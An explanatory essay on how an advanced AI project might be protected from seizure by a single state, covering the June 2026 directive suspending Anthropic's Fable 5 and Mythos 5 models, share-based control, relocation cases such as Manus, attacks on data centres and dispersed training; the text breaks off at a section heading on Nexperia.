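# Protecting an AI project from seizure by a single state: location, legal immunity and divided custody

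## What a state can seize, and how

An advanced AI project is a company or organisation that trains AI models at or near the limit of what anyone can build. Its offices, staff and data centres are all on some state's territory, where the government has police, courts and an army. That government may come to think the project is too important, or too dangerous, to leave under anyone else's control. Seizure means a state taking control of a project, by force, law or pressure, against its charter or the wishes of its other members. People who want to guard against seizure mostly fear that one government, or a few people inside one, would gain sole control of a technology that could decide wars and entrench a dictatorship.

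Some people have proposed structural hedges, which are arrangements that a project and its backers make in advance so that seizure becomes harder, slower, costlier or less rewarding, whatever the people in charge later want. A project might choose its location with this in mind, obtain legal immunity by treaty, or divide the model and the keys that control it among several countries.

For now, the problem concerns very few governments. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) observe in *Sovereign by necessity?* that a small number of firms in two states produce the most capable models, and they think all but a handful of other states can only partly build a capability of their own. But more than one state can have power over the same project. A host state is one where the project has offices, staff or data centres, so a project with data centres in four countries has at least four hosts. The home state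 is the one whose law governs the company as a legal person. A supplier state controls something the project has to keep buying. For the leading American companies, the United States is the home state and the main host, while the Netherlands, where the lithography firm ASML is based, and Taiwan, where the chip manufacturer TSMC is based, are supplier states.

### The parts of a project

The most compact thing a state can seize is the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) contrasts weights with nuclear capability because weights are a computer file and can spread around the world within hours. This helps a project that wants to get a copy out of its host's reach. It also lets the host take a copy and leave the original in place, after which no court can order the knowledge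 returned. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that a company may be unable to stop determined states from stealing its weights unless a government helps. The project may therefore need security help from the same state that could seize its weights.

Compute, the chips and data centres that train and run models, cannot be copied, and moving it is slow and conspicuous. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that policymakers can track a physical good much more easily than software, which can be copied endlessly. A project with enough money and time can rebuild its compute elsewhere. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, an essay by jhallard, a former engineer at a leading AI company, says that new chip orders take months or years, whereas a government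 could hand an existing data centre to a more compliant laboratory within weeks, if that laboratory was able to run it. A government with enough of the compute might not need the company at all. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* describes how a state project that monopolised computing resources could in effect ban large training runs anywhere else, with much the same result as nationalisation.

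Staff and training methods belong together because the staff carry much of the method in their heads. Written code and data are as easy to copy as weights, but the staff and their unwritten knowledge are harder to obtain. According to jhallard, there is no settled recipe for a leading model, a handful of researchers can determine whether a laboratory is at the front or in the middle of the field, and those researchers tend to be rich, opinionated and free to leave. Meta hired top people from its rivals at enormous salaries but had still not caught up when jhallard's essay appeared in early 2026. The essay then describes an imagined laboratory under increasing government coercion. Work slows, a few senior people leave, and investors and customers become alarmed. The government supports the company in return for board seats and oversight, and ends up controlling a company that is no longer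 at the frontier.

This gives a state a reason to hesitate, but it is hard to say how strong a reason. The scenario is invented, and the Meta case shows that buying a team is difficult, not that coercing one fails. The essay also notes that laboratories use their models to write the software that produces the next models, which weakens the case for hesitating. The more research a model can do, the fewer people a seizing state has to keep, and at some point the weights would supply much of the missing know-how.

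Controlling shares exist only as rights under the home state's law, so no one can copy them, and putting them beyond that state's reach means reorganising the company under foreign law. A project also needs a continuing supply of electricity and chips. Electricity comes from the local grid or from turbines next to the data centre, both of which the host state can control. Chips pass through several countries, any of which could hold them back. A supplier state cannot take over a project this way, but it can cut off the project's supplies, even after another state has seized it.

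### Four routes to control

Only a host state can physically take over the project, by sending officials or soldiers to occupy the data centre and offices. The state then has the hardware and any weights stored there in a form it can read, but it has no guarantee that staff will keep working.

Nationalisation by law transfers ownership of all or part of a company to the state. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed an American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act in 2026. According to Avi-Yonah's *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* (2026), the bill would make the largest AI companies pay a one-time tax of 50 percent of their equity into a public fund, and younger companies would become subject to the tax on reaching $200 million in annual AI sales. The executive branch has been acquiring stakes by bargaining. American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds* counts direct equity positions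 in more than a dozen companies, following a "golden share" in U.S. Steel. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) adds that the government often took its stake in exchange for federal money that originally carried no ownership conditions. A stake obtained by agreement is not a seizure, but it may make a later one easier, since the government would already be a part-owner.

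A government can also leave ownership unchanged and issue a binding order to stop selling a product, give the government access to a system, or train the model differently. The order usually comes from the home state, whose courts can reach the company's directors, but a host state can issue one for anything on its territory.

The remaining route is pressure. Without issuing an order, the government can penalise refusal by withholding export licences, denying visas to foreign staff or cutting off contracts. In early 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* describes the label as usually reserved for foreign adversaries. Supplier states also rely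 on pressure, because they control neither the territory where the project is located nor the company that runs it.

Governments are likely to combine these methods, starting with the milder ones. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats nationalisation as the far end of a continuum and argues that the real contest is over who holds the models, who may use them and who decides on their release. It expects the United States to begin with mandatory reporting and testing, then require permission for certain training runs and releases, then introduce classified work inside the laboratories, and nationalise them outright only in a crisis or if everything else fails. China has even less need of formal seizure. Its government can already steer a company through party channels, security reviews, model registration and the allocation of compute, and an outright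 takeover might drive away the engineers who make the company valuable. If that analysis is right, a hedge designed only against seizure by force, or only against expropriation, guards against the less likely cases.

### The June 2026 directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The clearest example so far of control without ownership lasted eighteen days. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. A week earlier President Trump had signed an executive order on government vetting of such models before release. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) notes that the order made participation voluntary for developers.

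According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government sent the company a letter on 12 June ordering it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and a second model. The order applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter did not specify the security concern.

It took the legal form of an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, can use such a letter to tell a single company, confidentially and with immediate effect, that it now needs a licence to export a particular thing. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the rule applied to people in California because the export regulations treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as a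 "deemed export" to that person's own country. The same essay calls the choice of provision odd. The department cited a rule about military-intelligence users in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to everyone in the world who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident, and to organisations incorporated outside the US.

Everyone lost access to both models within hours, even though the order allowed Americans to keep using them. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. A check at login would not have been enough because, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig notes in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, people could also reach the models through software that customers had built on them, customers' internal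 tools, and autonomous agents sending requests on somebody's behalf. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the result "a global kill switch".

The trigger was a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and provides some of its compute. They had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, so that it identified software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code to exploit one. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, described this as a grave flaw that Anthropic had refused to fix. Anthropic replied that every other model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. The joint review of the evidence took place only after the shutdown.

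It is also doubtful that the department had the power it used. The weights never left Anthropic's servers; users only sent questions and received answers. The Bureau had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules, and Rozenshtein points out that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend those rules to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the rules did not already cover it. The government's best reply, as Harvard Law Review reconstructs it, is that a foreign laboratory can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers. Neither these legal doubts nor the lawsuit that a firm called Legion Legaltech filed on 23 June kept the models online. Anthropic said publicly that it disagreed with the order but complied the same evening. A good argument in court therefore offers a project little protection in the first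 few weeks.

The standoff ended through negotiation. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a first group of American users, which *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. On 30 June it lifted the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic, as conditions, to look for security risks and deal with them, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these models and future ones. The Commerce Department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic fell short or circumstances changed. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent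 of cases, and promised early access to future models, dedicated staff and a significant allocation of compute for government testing.

The government decided who could use the company's best product and gained a say over the next ones, without any shares changing hands or any official entering a data centre. But it did not gain the use of the model for purposes the company opposed. An order to stop is easy to write and check, unlike an order to build. jhallard illustrates the difficulty with an imagined government that wants a model's refusals trained away. It would have to compel engineers to make something that does not yet exist, and it could hardly specify what.

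### Control through two shares

A government that wanted to direct a company's work, and not merely halt it, might try to acquire its shares. In November 2026, as Anthropic prepared to sell stock to the public at a target valuation of $1.4 trillion, the writer Keith Porcaro argued that this might not be ruinously expensive.

*Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) starts from the US Constitution, which lets the government take private property, including stock, if it pays "just compensation". If a company has 100 million identical shares at $2 each, buying all of them costs $200 million. Taking 51 percent costs $102 million and gives the government the same power to hire and fire the board. At many technology companies, however, voting power doesn't match stock ownership. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, owns about 13 percent of Meta's stock and controls 61 percent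 of its votes.

At Anthropic, a trust will hold a single "Class T" share, with the right to appoint a majority of the board, and a company belonging to the founders will hold a "Class F" share with 50.1 percent of the voting power. Together the two shares control the company but carry no claim to its economic value, so a government could try to take only those two and leave the investors' stock alone. Porcaro thinks the government would owe some compensation, because control is worth something, but possibly far less than $1.4 trillion. The investors might have little legal basis for complaint, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors may put its mission ahead of profit, and it warns in its prospectus that the trust may act against shareholders' interests.

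The argument depends on how a court would value control, and there is little evidence of what it would decide. Buyers routinely pay a premium for control of a company, so judges might set a high figure. Porcaro concedes that the approach would be novel, that courts might be sceptical, that a president might need Congress's approval, and that engineers could flee. Even so, special shares protect a company's mission from its investors by giving control to very few people, which means a state would have to take less than the company's headline valuation suggests. Only the home state can readily use this method, because the shares exist under its law.

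### Two proposals for a protected project

Several writers have suggested how to set up an AI project so that no single government can seize it. The two most explicit proposals concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work that people do.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the first in the working paper *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). One or more ordinary corporations, probably in the United States, would develop AGI and sell shares to investors everywhere, whether individuals, sovereign wealth funds or foreign governments, including rivals such as China. Each country's holding might be capped at 20 percent. Bostrom wants to rely on property law because it is old and well entrenched, and to give powerful people in many countries a personal stake in defending the company. The host government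 could still regulate the company, block a product or halt development until the company met safety standards. It would give up options such as nationalising the company, imposing special punitive taxes on it or forcing foreigners to sell. Because the model protects owners from losing their property more than it protects managers from government instructions, an order like that of June 2026 could be compatible with it.

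In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work-in-progress note, the philosopher William MacAskill describes an "Intelsat for AGI", named after the intergovernmental consortium that built a worldwide satellite network. The project would aim to hold a temporary monopoly on AGI development, so that its developers could slow down at dangerous moments, and to ensure that no single country ends up controlling the result. The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the chip supply chain. Other countries, including China, could buy in later. Companies could also buy in, but without votes. Members would agree not to train the most advanced models outside the project, which would contract the work to one or more existing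 companies. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes and the other founders 15 percent between them. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders, so at least five founders besides the United States would have to agree.

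The host state could seize Bostrom's corporation by breaking its promise to the private owners. In MacAskill's project, the host is already the majority partner, and the fear is that once AGI exists it will take full control of the data centres and stop asking for the other partners' votes.

### Four things a hedge can do

A hedge can block a seizure, delay it, reduce what the state gains by it, or raise its price. A rough formula helps to keep these apart. A government that calculates coolly will seize a project when

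*p* × *G* − *C* > *K*

where *p* is the chance that the attempt succeeds, *G* the value of what the government would then hold, *C* the price it pays in money, lost staff, retaliation and reputation, and *K* what it would get from the project by leaving it alone. A block brings *p* close to zero. Reducing the gain lowers *G*, and raising the price increases *C*. Delay works less directly. It gives other governments and the staff time to react, and it lowers *G* if the prize goes stale, as a captured model may within a few months when competitors keep improving theirs. Where the prize is a decisive lead over everyone else, a short delay may change very little.

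Real governments do not reason this neatly, and a frightened one may not consider the penalty for seizure at all, but the formula shows how hedges and penalties differ when the stakes are high. Suppose AGI makes the project ten times as valuable to its host. A hedge that halves what the host can capture still halves it, but a fixed penalty, such as compensation or a quarrel with an ally, is now a tenth as large relative to the prize. Penalties can remain as effective only if they grow with the stakes, for instance because other states would retaliate harder over a bigger loss, or if *K* also grows because the host benefits greatly from an independent project.

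The same safeguard may also protect well against one route to seizure and poorly against another. Data centres abroad reduce what soldiers can capture at home, but they would have made no difference on 12 June, when the order bound Anthropic regardless of where its machines were.

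## Choosing where to put the project

People who run an AI project and do not trust their government can move the project abroad, or spread it over several countries so that no single government has all of it. Moving is harder than it looks, because the company, the data centres and the staff may each be in a different place, and the old government usually keeps some power over all of them.

### Moving the company

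Suppose an American AI company forms a new parent in Switzerland, and its shareholders exchange their old shares for Swiss ones. American courts could not then easily transfer the parent's shares or replace its directors, so a government that wanted to take only the special control shares, as Porcaro imagined, would need a Swiss court to cooperate. But the American subsidiary would still have its staff, contracts and machines, and the US government could take it over instead. Under a 2004 tax law, the new parent would also still count as American for tax purposes if the old shareholders owned at least 80 percent of it and the company did little business in Switzerland.

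Bostrom suggests a milder version in which overseas holding companies own some of the intellectual property. Oil and mining companies use similar arrangements in countries with unstable governments. Such an arrangement helps with ownership disputes, but it does little to stop a determined court from obtaining information.

American courts can reach data stored abroad if the company holding it is subject to American jurisdiction. In 2013 American investigators served a warrant on Microsoft for emails that it stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused, and in 2016 a federal appeals court agreed that the warrant did not extend to Ireland. In 2018, while the case was before the Supreme Court, Congress passed the CLOUD Act. It requires providers of communications or cloud services under American jurisdiction to hand over customers' data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever the server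 is. A Swiss project that rented machines in Frankfurt from Amazon or Google would therefore still be storing its weights with a company that American courts can compel. Anton Carniaux, Microsoft's head of legal affairs in France, told a French Senate inquiry under oath in 2025 that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without French consent.

The act is narrower than many people assume, though. Investigators need a warrant or similar order in a criminal case, and they get a copy of some data but no right to run the project. If a customer encrypts the data and keeps the key, the provider has nothing readable to hand over. In ordinary training, however, the weights have to be readable on the machines that train the model.

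Renting from a foreign provider doesn't fully protect the project either if the provider does business in America. In the early 1980s a Florida grand jury subpoenaed the Miami office of the Bank of Nova Scotia, a Canadian bank, for records at its Cayman Islands branch. Cayman secrecy law restricted disclosure, but the American court still fined the bank about $1.8 million for its delay. A company is safe from such orders only if it has nothing in the United States that a court can fine or close. For a leading AI company, that would mean giving up its American customers and many of its investors.

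### Moving the data centres

American export law covers American goods wherever they are, and some foreign-made goods whose manufacturers used American technology. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips in California, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan, partly with American equipment. A chip that goes straight from Taiwan to a data centre in the Gulf may therefore need an American licence, which can set conditions on who uses the chip.

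For years these rules had a large gap, because a Chinese laboratory could rent Nvidia chips in a country such as Malaysia without importing any. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows that gap. Advanced AI chips now need a licence if they are for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). So the United States can influence whom a data centre in a third country serves, even if neither the owner nor the customer is American.

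The Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses overseas access entirely, according to unnamed sources in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). This forecast comes from inside an affected company, and the rule may not cut off access completely. If the forecast is about right, a supplier state can make a project slow and uncompetitive without being able to stop it.

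The rule concerns China, but a similar one could apply to an American laboratory that had moved to a country the US government disliked. Existing chips would keep working, so a project that left with a full stock of hardware would have some time, but it would lose ground as its competitors bought newer chips.

Moving the weights can require permission too. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The Trump administration dropped it that May, before companies had to comply, but the directive of June 2026 showed that the government could restrict access to a model by letter. A project that waits until its model is valuable may need an export licence from the government it is trying to leave. This favours moving early, when the government has little reason to object, although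 the project also has less reason to move at that stage.

### Moving the people: Manus in Singapore

China's treatment of Manus is the best recent test of whether relocating protects an AI project. Manus makes AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as research with little human input. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, started in Beijing and moved its office to Singapore in July 2025. That December, Meta announced that it was buying Manus, by then formally a Singaporean company, for about $2 billion and that the startup would close its operations in China.

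Chinese officials did not accept this. China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026) reports that in January the Ministry of Commerce began to assess whether the deal complied with rules on export controls, technology transfer and outbound investment. In March the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, summoned the co-founders Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao to Beijing from Singapore, where both were based. Officials there questioned them about possible breaches of foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave the country, according to Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026), which relies on the Financial Times.

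On 27 April the commission prohibited the acquisition and ordered the parties to undo it. *China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal* (Gordon, 2026) pointed out that it was unclear how they could. Manus's employees had already joined Meta's AI team, and investors such as Tencent had received their money. But from the beginning of June, Meta barred Manus staff from its internal data systems, according to *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (The Business Times, 2026). In August Manus announced that it would become independent again and delete data that some users had generated since the purchase. *Efter stoppad Meta-affär* (Stenlund, 2026) reports that Manus's founders and investors bought the company back.

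In October, ten months after Manus sold itself to an American buyer, its parent company raised more than $500 million from largely Chinese backers. AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), whose headline gives the sum in Singapore dollars, says that Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, two investment firms with deep roots in China, led the round, and that Tencent was among the existing investors who joined. The article also cites an earlier report that Manus, which had moved abroad, was considering a joint venture incorporated in China, a step that could lead to a listing in Hong Kong.

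China decided who could own Manus, but this was not a seizure in the full sense, since China took no shares and did not direct the company's work. As far as the published accounts show, it acted without Singapore's help. The founders were within China's reach once they entered the country, and the buyer, Meta, also had business to lose there. Meta's annual report for 2024 attributes about a tenth of its revenue to customers in China. It is hard to know which mattered more. Founders who had refused the summons might have kept their freedom, at some risk to relatives and property in China, and a buyer with no Chinese business might have ignored the order.

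There is reason to think that China would go at least as far to keep a more important company. Gordon doubts that Manus was particularly strategic, and suspects that officials acted partly because the company had so clearly tried to shed its Chinese identity, a practice known as "Singapore-washing". The damage to China's reputation did not deter them, even though Beijing's moves against the payments company Ant in 2020 and the ride-hailing company Didi in 2021 had, by Gordon's account, chilled the Chinese technology sector for years. Gordon expects some Chinese founders to conclude that they should set up abroad from the start. Beijing could then no longer argue that the technology came from China, though the founders would still be Chinese citizens.

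### Visas and passports

The United States also regulates some of its people's work wherever they live. In October 2022 it barred "US persons", including citizens and permanent residents living abroad, from helping to make advanced chips in China without a licence. The Dutch firm ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. A comparable rule for AI could force Americans at a relocated laboratory to choose between keeping their jobs and obeying US law. The government can also revoke a citizen's passport on national security grounds, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 1981 in the case of Philip Agee, a former CIA officer who was exposing agents from abroad.

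Visas give the US government power over foreigners in the United States. In the prospectus it filed in October 2026, Anthropic told investors that its public positions on AI policy could lead to "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel". Immigration authorities approved 219 people for H-1B visas through Anthropic between fiscal years 2021 and 2026, according to *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026). These visas let American employers hire foreigners for specialised jobs, and a holder who loses the job has 60 days to find another basis for staying. The administration has proposed abolishing that grace period. It has also suspended Microsoft, Adobe and several other technology companies from a programme that is a key step towards permanent residence for some foreign workers.

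The prospectus is weak evidence that the government plans to do this to Anthropic. Companies list every risk they can think of, because investors may sue over an omission. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*, quotes the warning alongside broader language about "disproportionate regulatory action". EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Visa Risks Tied to Its AI Policy Advocacy* (2026) notes that the filing identifies no visa action that has happened. Still, this kind of pressure would be easy to apply. An official can refuse to renew a few dozen visas without having to win an argument about property rights, and can hurt a laboratory badly if key staff have to leave.

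The two governments' methods have opposite effects on a project considering a move. An exit ban keeps people in and works best on founders who have not yet left or who come back. Visa refusals push people out and might even help a rival host recruit them.

### Hosts that cannot defend the site

A friendly host also has to be able to protect the project. On 28 February 2026 American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Bisnow's *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers* describes how Iran responded with drones and missiles against the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and other Gulf states. The next day drones hit two Amazon data centres in the Emirates directly. A drone that landed nearby damaged a third centre, in Bahrain, according to Amazon's statement in Fortune (2026).

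Amazon divides its cloud regions into "availability zones", groups of data centres that it keeps apart so that one accident does not disable them all. The attack took two of the three zones in the Emirates offline. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that Iran confirmed it had targeted the sites. It also cites the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, for the view that this was the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of this size. Kahn (2026) describes outages in banking and payments. Distance between buildings protects against fires and power cuts, but evidently much less against an enemy that can aim at several of them on the same day.

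The Emirates is rich and has modern air defences, but it could not keep every drone out. A data centre that trains leading models is also hard to hide, since it needs hundreds of megawatts of power and heavy cooling. An attacker can destroy the machines without gaining control of the project, so these strikes were not seizures. But a state that can credibly threaten to destroy a site can demand that the host close it, restrict it or share what it produces.

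A small host country can get protection from a powerful ally, but the ally is likely to want something in return. One example is the American government's dealings with Abu Dhabi, where the AI company G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems as it sought closer ties with American suppliers. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024. An American project that moved to the Gulf to escape the American government would still rely on it for chips and probably for missile defence. A neutral country far from likely wars would be a better choice, if it had enough electricity and could still buy chips.

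### Platforms at sea and data centres in orbit

Some people have tried to do without a host state. In 2000 the company HavenCo began offering data storage on Sealand, a British anti-aircraft platform in the North Sea built during the Second World War. Paddy Roy Bates's family had occupied it in 1967 and declared it a country. HavenCo promised its customers freedom from almost all regulation. But Britain had extended its territorial waters from three to twelve nautical miles in 1987, which put the platform inside them, and no state recognised Sealand's independence.

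Britain did not need to intervene. James Grimmelmann's *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law* (2012) recounts how the company attracted few customers and quarrelled with the Bates family, who objected to hosting a service that might infringe film copyrights. The family then took over the business, and Ryan Lackey, one of the founders, complained that Sealand had in effect nationalised it. HavenCo had chosen a host with no courts, no parliament and no reputation to protect, so it had nobody to appeal to when the host changed its mind.

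A ship in international waters is under the jurisdiction of the state whose flag it flies, and foreign warships may board a ship without a flag. A fixed platform within 200 nautical miles of a coast is generally under the coastal state's jurisdiction. Either way, a state would still be responsible for the project, power would be expensive, and somebody else would control the cable or radio link.

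Orbit has become a more serious possibility. In November 2025 the American startup Starcloud launched a satellite carrying an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip, and Google has planned its own experiments. A data centre in orbit would be beyond the reach of local police and soldiers, but one government would still be in charge of it, usually the one the project was already under. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the state that registers an object keeps jurisdiction and control over it in space, and states must authorise and continually supervise what their companies do there. The operator would also need launch services, radio frequencies and ground stations.

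### Spreading the project: the plan of 1946

If every site has a government that might seize it, a project can try to make any single seizure worth little. The best-known early version of this idea, applied to nuclear plants, appeared in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, which the US State Department published in March 1946. It is commonly called the Acheson-Lilienthal report. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, chaired the committee behind it. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired the consultants who wrote it, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer.

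The consultants thought that inspectors could not reliably police rival national nuclear programmes. They proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would control uranium mines and run all the dangerous plants, including those that enriched uranium or produced plutonium. States could keep safer activities such as research with small reactors. Inspectors would not have to guess at a government's intentions, because running any dangerous plant would break the agreement.

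The Authority's plants had to stand on somebody's territory. In 1946 the important ones were all in the United States, at sites such as Oak Ridge and Hanford, so other countries had to trust American intentions. The consultants wanted the Authority to distribute its plants and stocks to keep a balance among nations. A government could still send soldiers into the plants on its soil, but everyone would know at once, because the soldiers would be evicting an international staff. The seizing state would then have to turn the plants and materials into bombs. Other states would have comparable plants on their own territory and could start making weapons too, so the seizing state would gain only a short head start.

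The protection therefore depended on the other states being willing and able to use what they had, not on stopping the soldiers. Governments never put the plan into effect, so nobody knows whether those states would have been.

### What half a project is worth

MacAskill's plan for Forethought also spreads data centres across the founding members, but it puts 50 percent of the computing power in the United States. This is partly because the project has to appeal to Washington, and partly because electricity is generally cheaper and easier to add in the United States than in other likely founding countries. If the other eight founders shared the rest equally, each would have 6.25 percent.

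This is far from the balance of 1946. If the United States seized its half, it would have as much of the project's compute as everyone else combined, but eight times as much as any other member. The other eight governments could match it only by pooling their machines quickly, while the United States, a much stronger ally, urged some of them to stay out. If the nine founders divided the compute equally, each would have about 11 percent, and a state that seized its site would face eight others of the same size. But the United States would have much less reason to join such a project.

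Even the figure of 50 percent makes the arrangement look safer than it is, because it covers only the project's own machines. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz and colleagues estimated that the United States hosted about three-quarters of the computing power in their worldwide dataset. A government prepared to break a treaty with its allies could presumably also requisition commercial data centres at home. Other hosts could do the same, but most have far less to requisition.

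Half the compute is also worth more than half the project if the seized site contains a complete copy of the weights. The state would then have the whole model and could run half as many copies of it. For training the next model, it could take twice as long and do the same amount of computing. Or it could keep to the schedule and accept a somewhat worse model. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula for a model's prediction error. When developers choose the size of the model and the amount of data well, the part of the error that more training can remove shrinks with compute *C* roughly as

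error ∝ *C*<sup>−0.15</sup>

Halving *C* raises that part of the error by a factor of 2<sup>0.15</sup>, or about 11 percent. Nobody can translate this precisely into lost ability, and newer training methods differ from the ones Hoffmann and colleagues studied. But it suggests that losing half the machines would set a seizer back some months rather than halve what the project can do.

Whether months matter depends on what the other countries do in that time. If they have the same model and keep working, the seizing state has turned a shared lead into a roughly even race. If their chips sit idle because the only complete weights, or the best engineers, were in the seizing state, that state has a monopoly. The second case is likely by default, since a company tends to put its best people and its newest model in one place. To resemble the 1946 plan, a project would have to keep complete, current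 copies of the model, and teams able to work with them, in several countries. But each extra copy is another that a spy or a host country could take. MacAskill wants to avoid this risk by encrypting the weights and distributing parts of them among the founders.

Bostrom expects a more modest benefit from spreading assets across countries. The American government may be less inclined to attempt confiscation if it knows it would miss important data centres and weights overseas. As a last resort, other governments could also seize the assets on their own soil if the United States broke its promises.

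But a government that can seize a site in retaliation can also seize it first, so each new host adds a risk, even if a smaller one. The home state can also act through the company before taking it over. Washington, for example, could order managers in California to return or wipe the foreign copies of the weights, and announce the takeover afterwards. Those copies are safe only if people outside the home state's reach control them. Bostrom himself also says the dispersal should go only as far as security allows.

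### Training one model across distant sites

Spreading a project over several countries would make little sense if the sites could not work together. Until a few years ago, they mostly could not train a large model together, because the chips had to exchange too much data. Thousands of chips each process a different batch of text, and after every step they have to average their corrections to the model's weights. For a model with a trillion parameters, one set of corrections comes to 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. A 100-gigabit-per-second line between two countries would need 160 seconds to send it. If the computation for each step took ten seconds, the chips would be idle about 94 percent of the time.

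*DiLoCo* (2023), by Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes a way to avoid most of this delay. Each site trains its own copy of the model for several hundred steps. The sites then exchange only the overall change in their weights, a second procedure combines these changes, and every site resumes training from the result. Eight groups of machines that exchanged updates every 500 steps did as well as ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. In the example above, the sites would lose 160 seconds in about every 5,000, or about 3 percent of their time.

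The models in that experiment were small, with at most 400 million parameters. In 2024 the startup Prime Intellect used a version of the method to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Up to 14 groups of eight chips took part, across three continents. The chips spent 83 percent of their time computing when they were spread around the world and 96 percent when they were all in the United States. Charles and colleagues showed in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) that DiLoCo performs better relative to ordinary training as models grow. In 2026 volunteers finished training Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens.

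Decentralized training projects remain far behind the leading laboratories. In *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI estimated that the largest of them used about a thousandth of the compute of a leading model. Their compute was growing about 20-fold a year, while the compute of leading models was growing about fivefold, so the gap was shrinking by a factor of four each year. At that rate it would close in five years, though growth that fast rarely lasts.

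But volunteers on the open internet are a poor guide to what governments could do with dedicated fibre. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several of its own data centres in 2023. A separate Epoch AI study, *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (2025), concluded that a company could spread a 10-gigawatt training run over about two dozen sites, thousands of kilometres apart. The obstacles to training across allied countries now look more political and organisational than technical. Someone has to keep the sites on one schedule, and a host can delay the work by disputing a software update.

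The methods that work best for training across several sites have mixed value as a hedge against seizure. DiLoCo tolerates sites dropping out, so if one state seized its data centre, the others could continue training from the last exchange, which is close to what the consultants of 1946 wanted. But each site has a complete copy of the weights, so the state that seized its data centre could also continue training.

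A project could instead give each site only some layers of the model, so that no site ever had all of it. The sites would have to exchange intermediate results constantly, which is much harder over long distances. *Protocol Models* (2025), from the company Pluralis, reports compressing this traffic by up to 99 percent, enough to train models with billions of parameters over ordinary internet connections. Nobody has shown that this method works for a leading model. Splitting the model this way would also let any host stop the project, because the model could not run if any piece were missing.

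### Nexperia: a company in two halves

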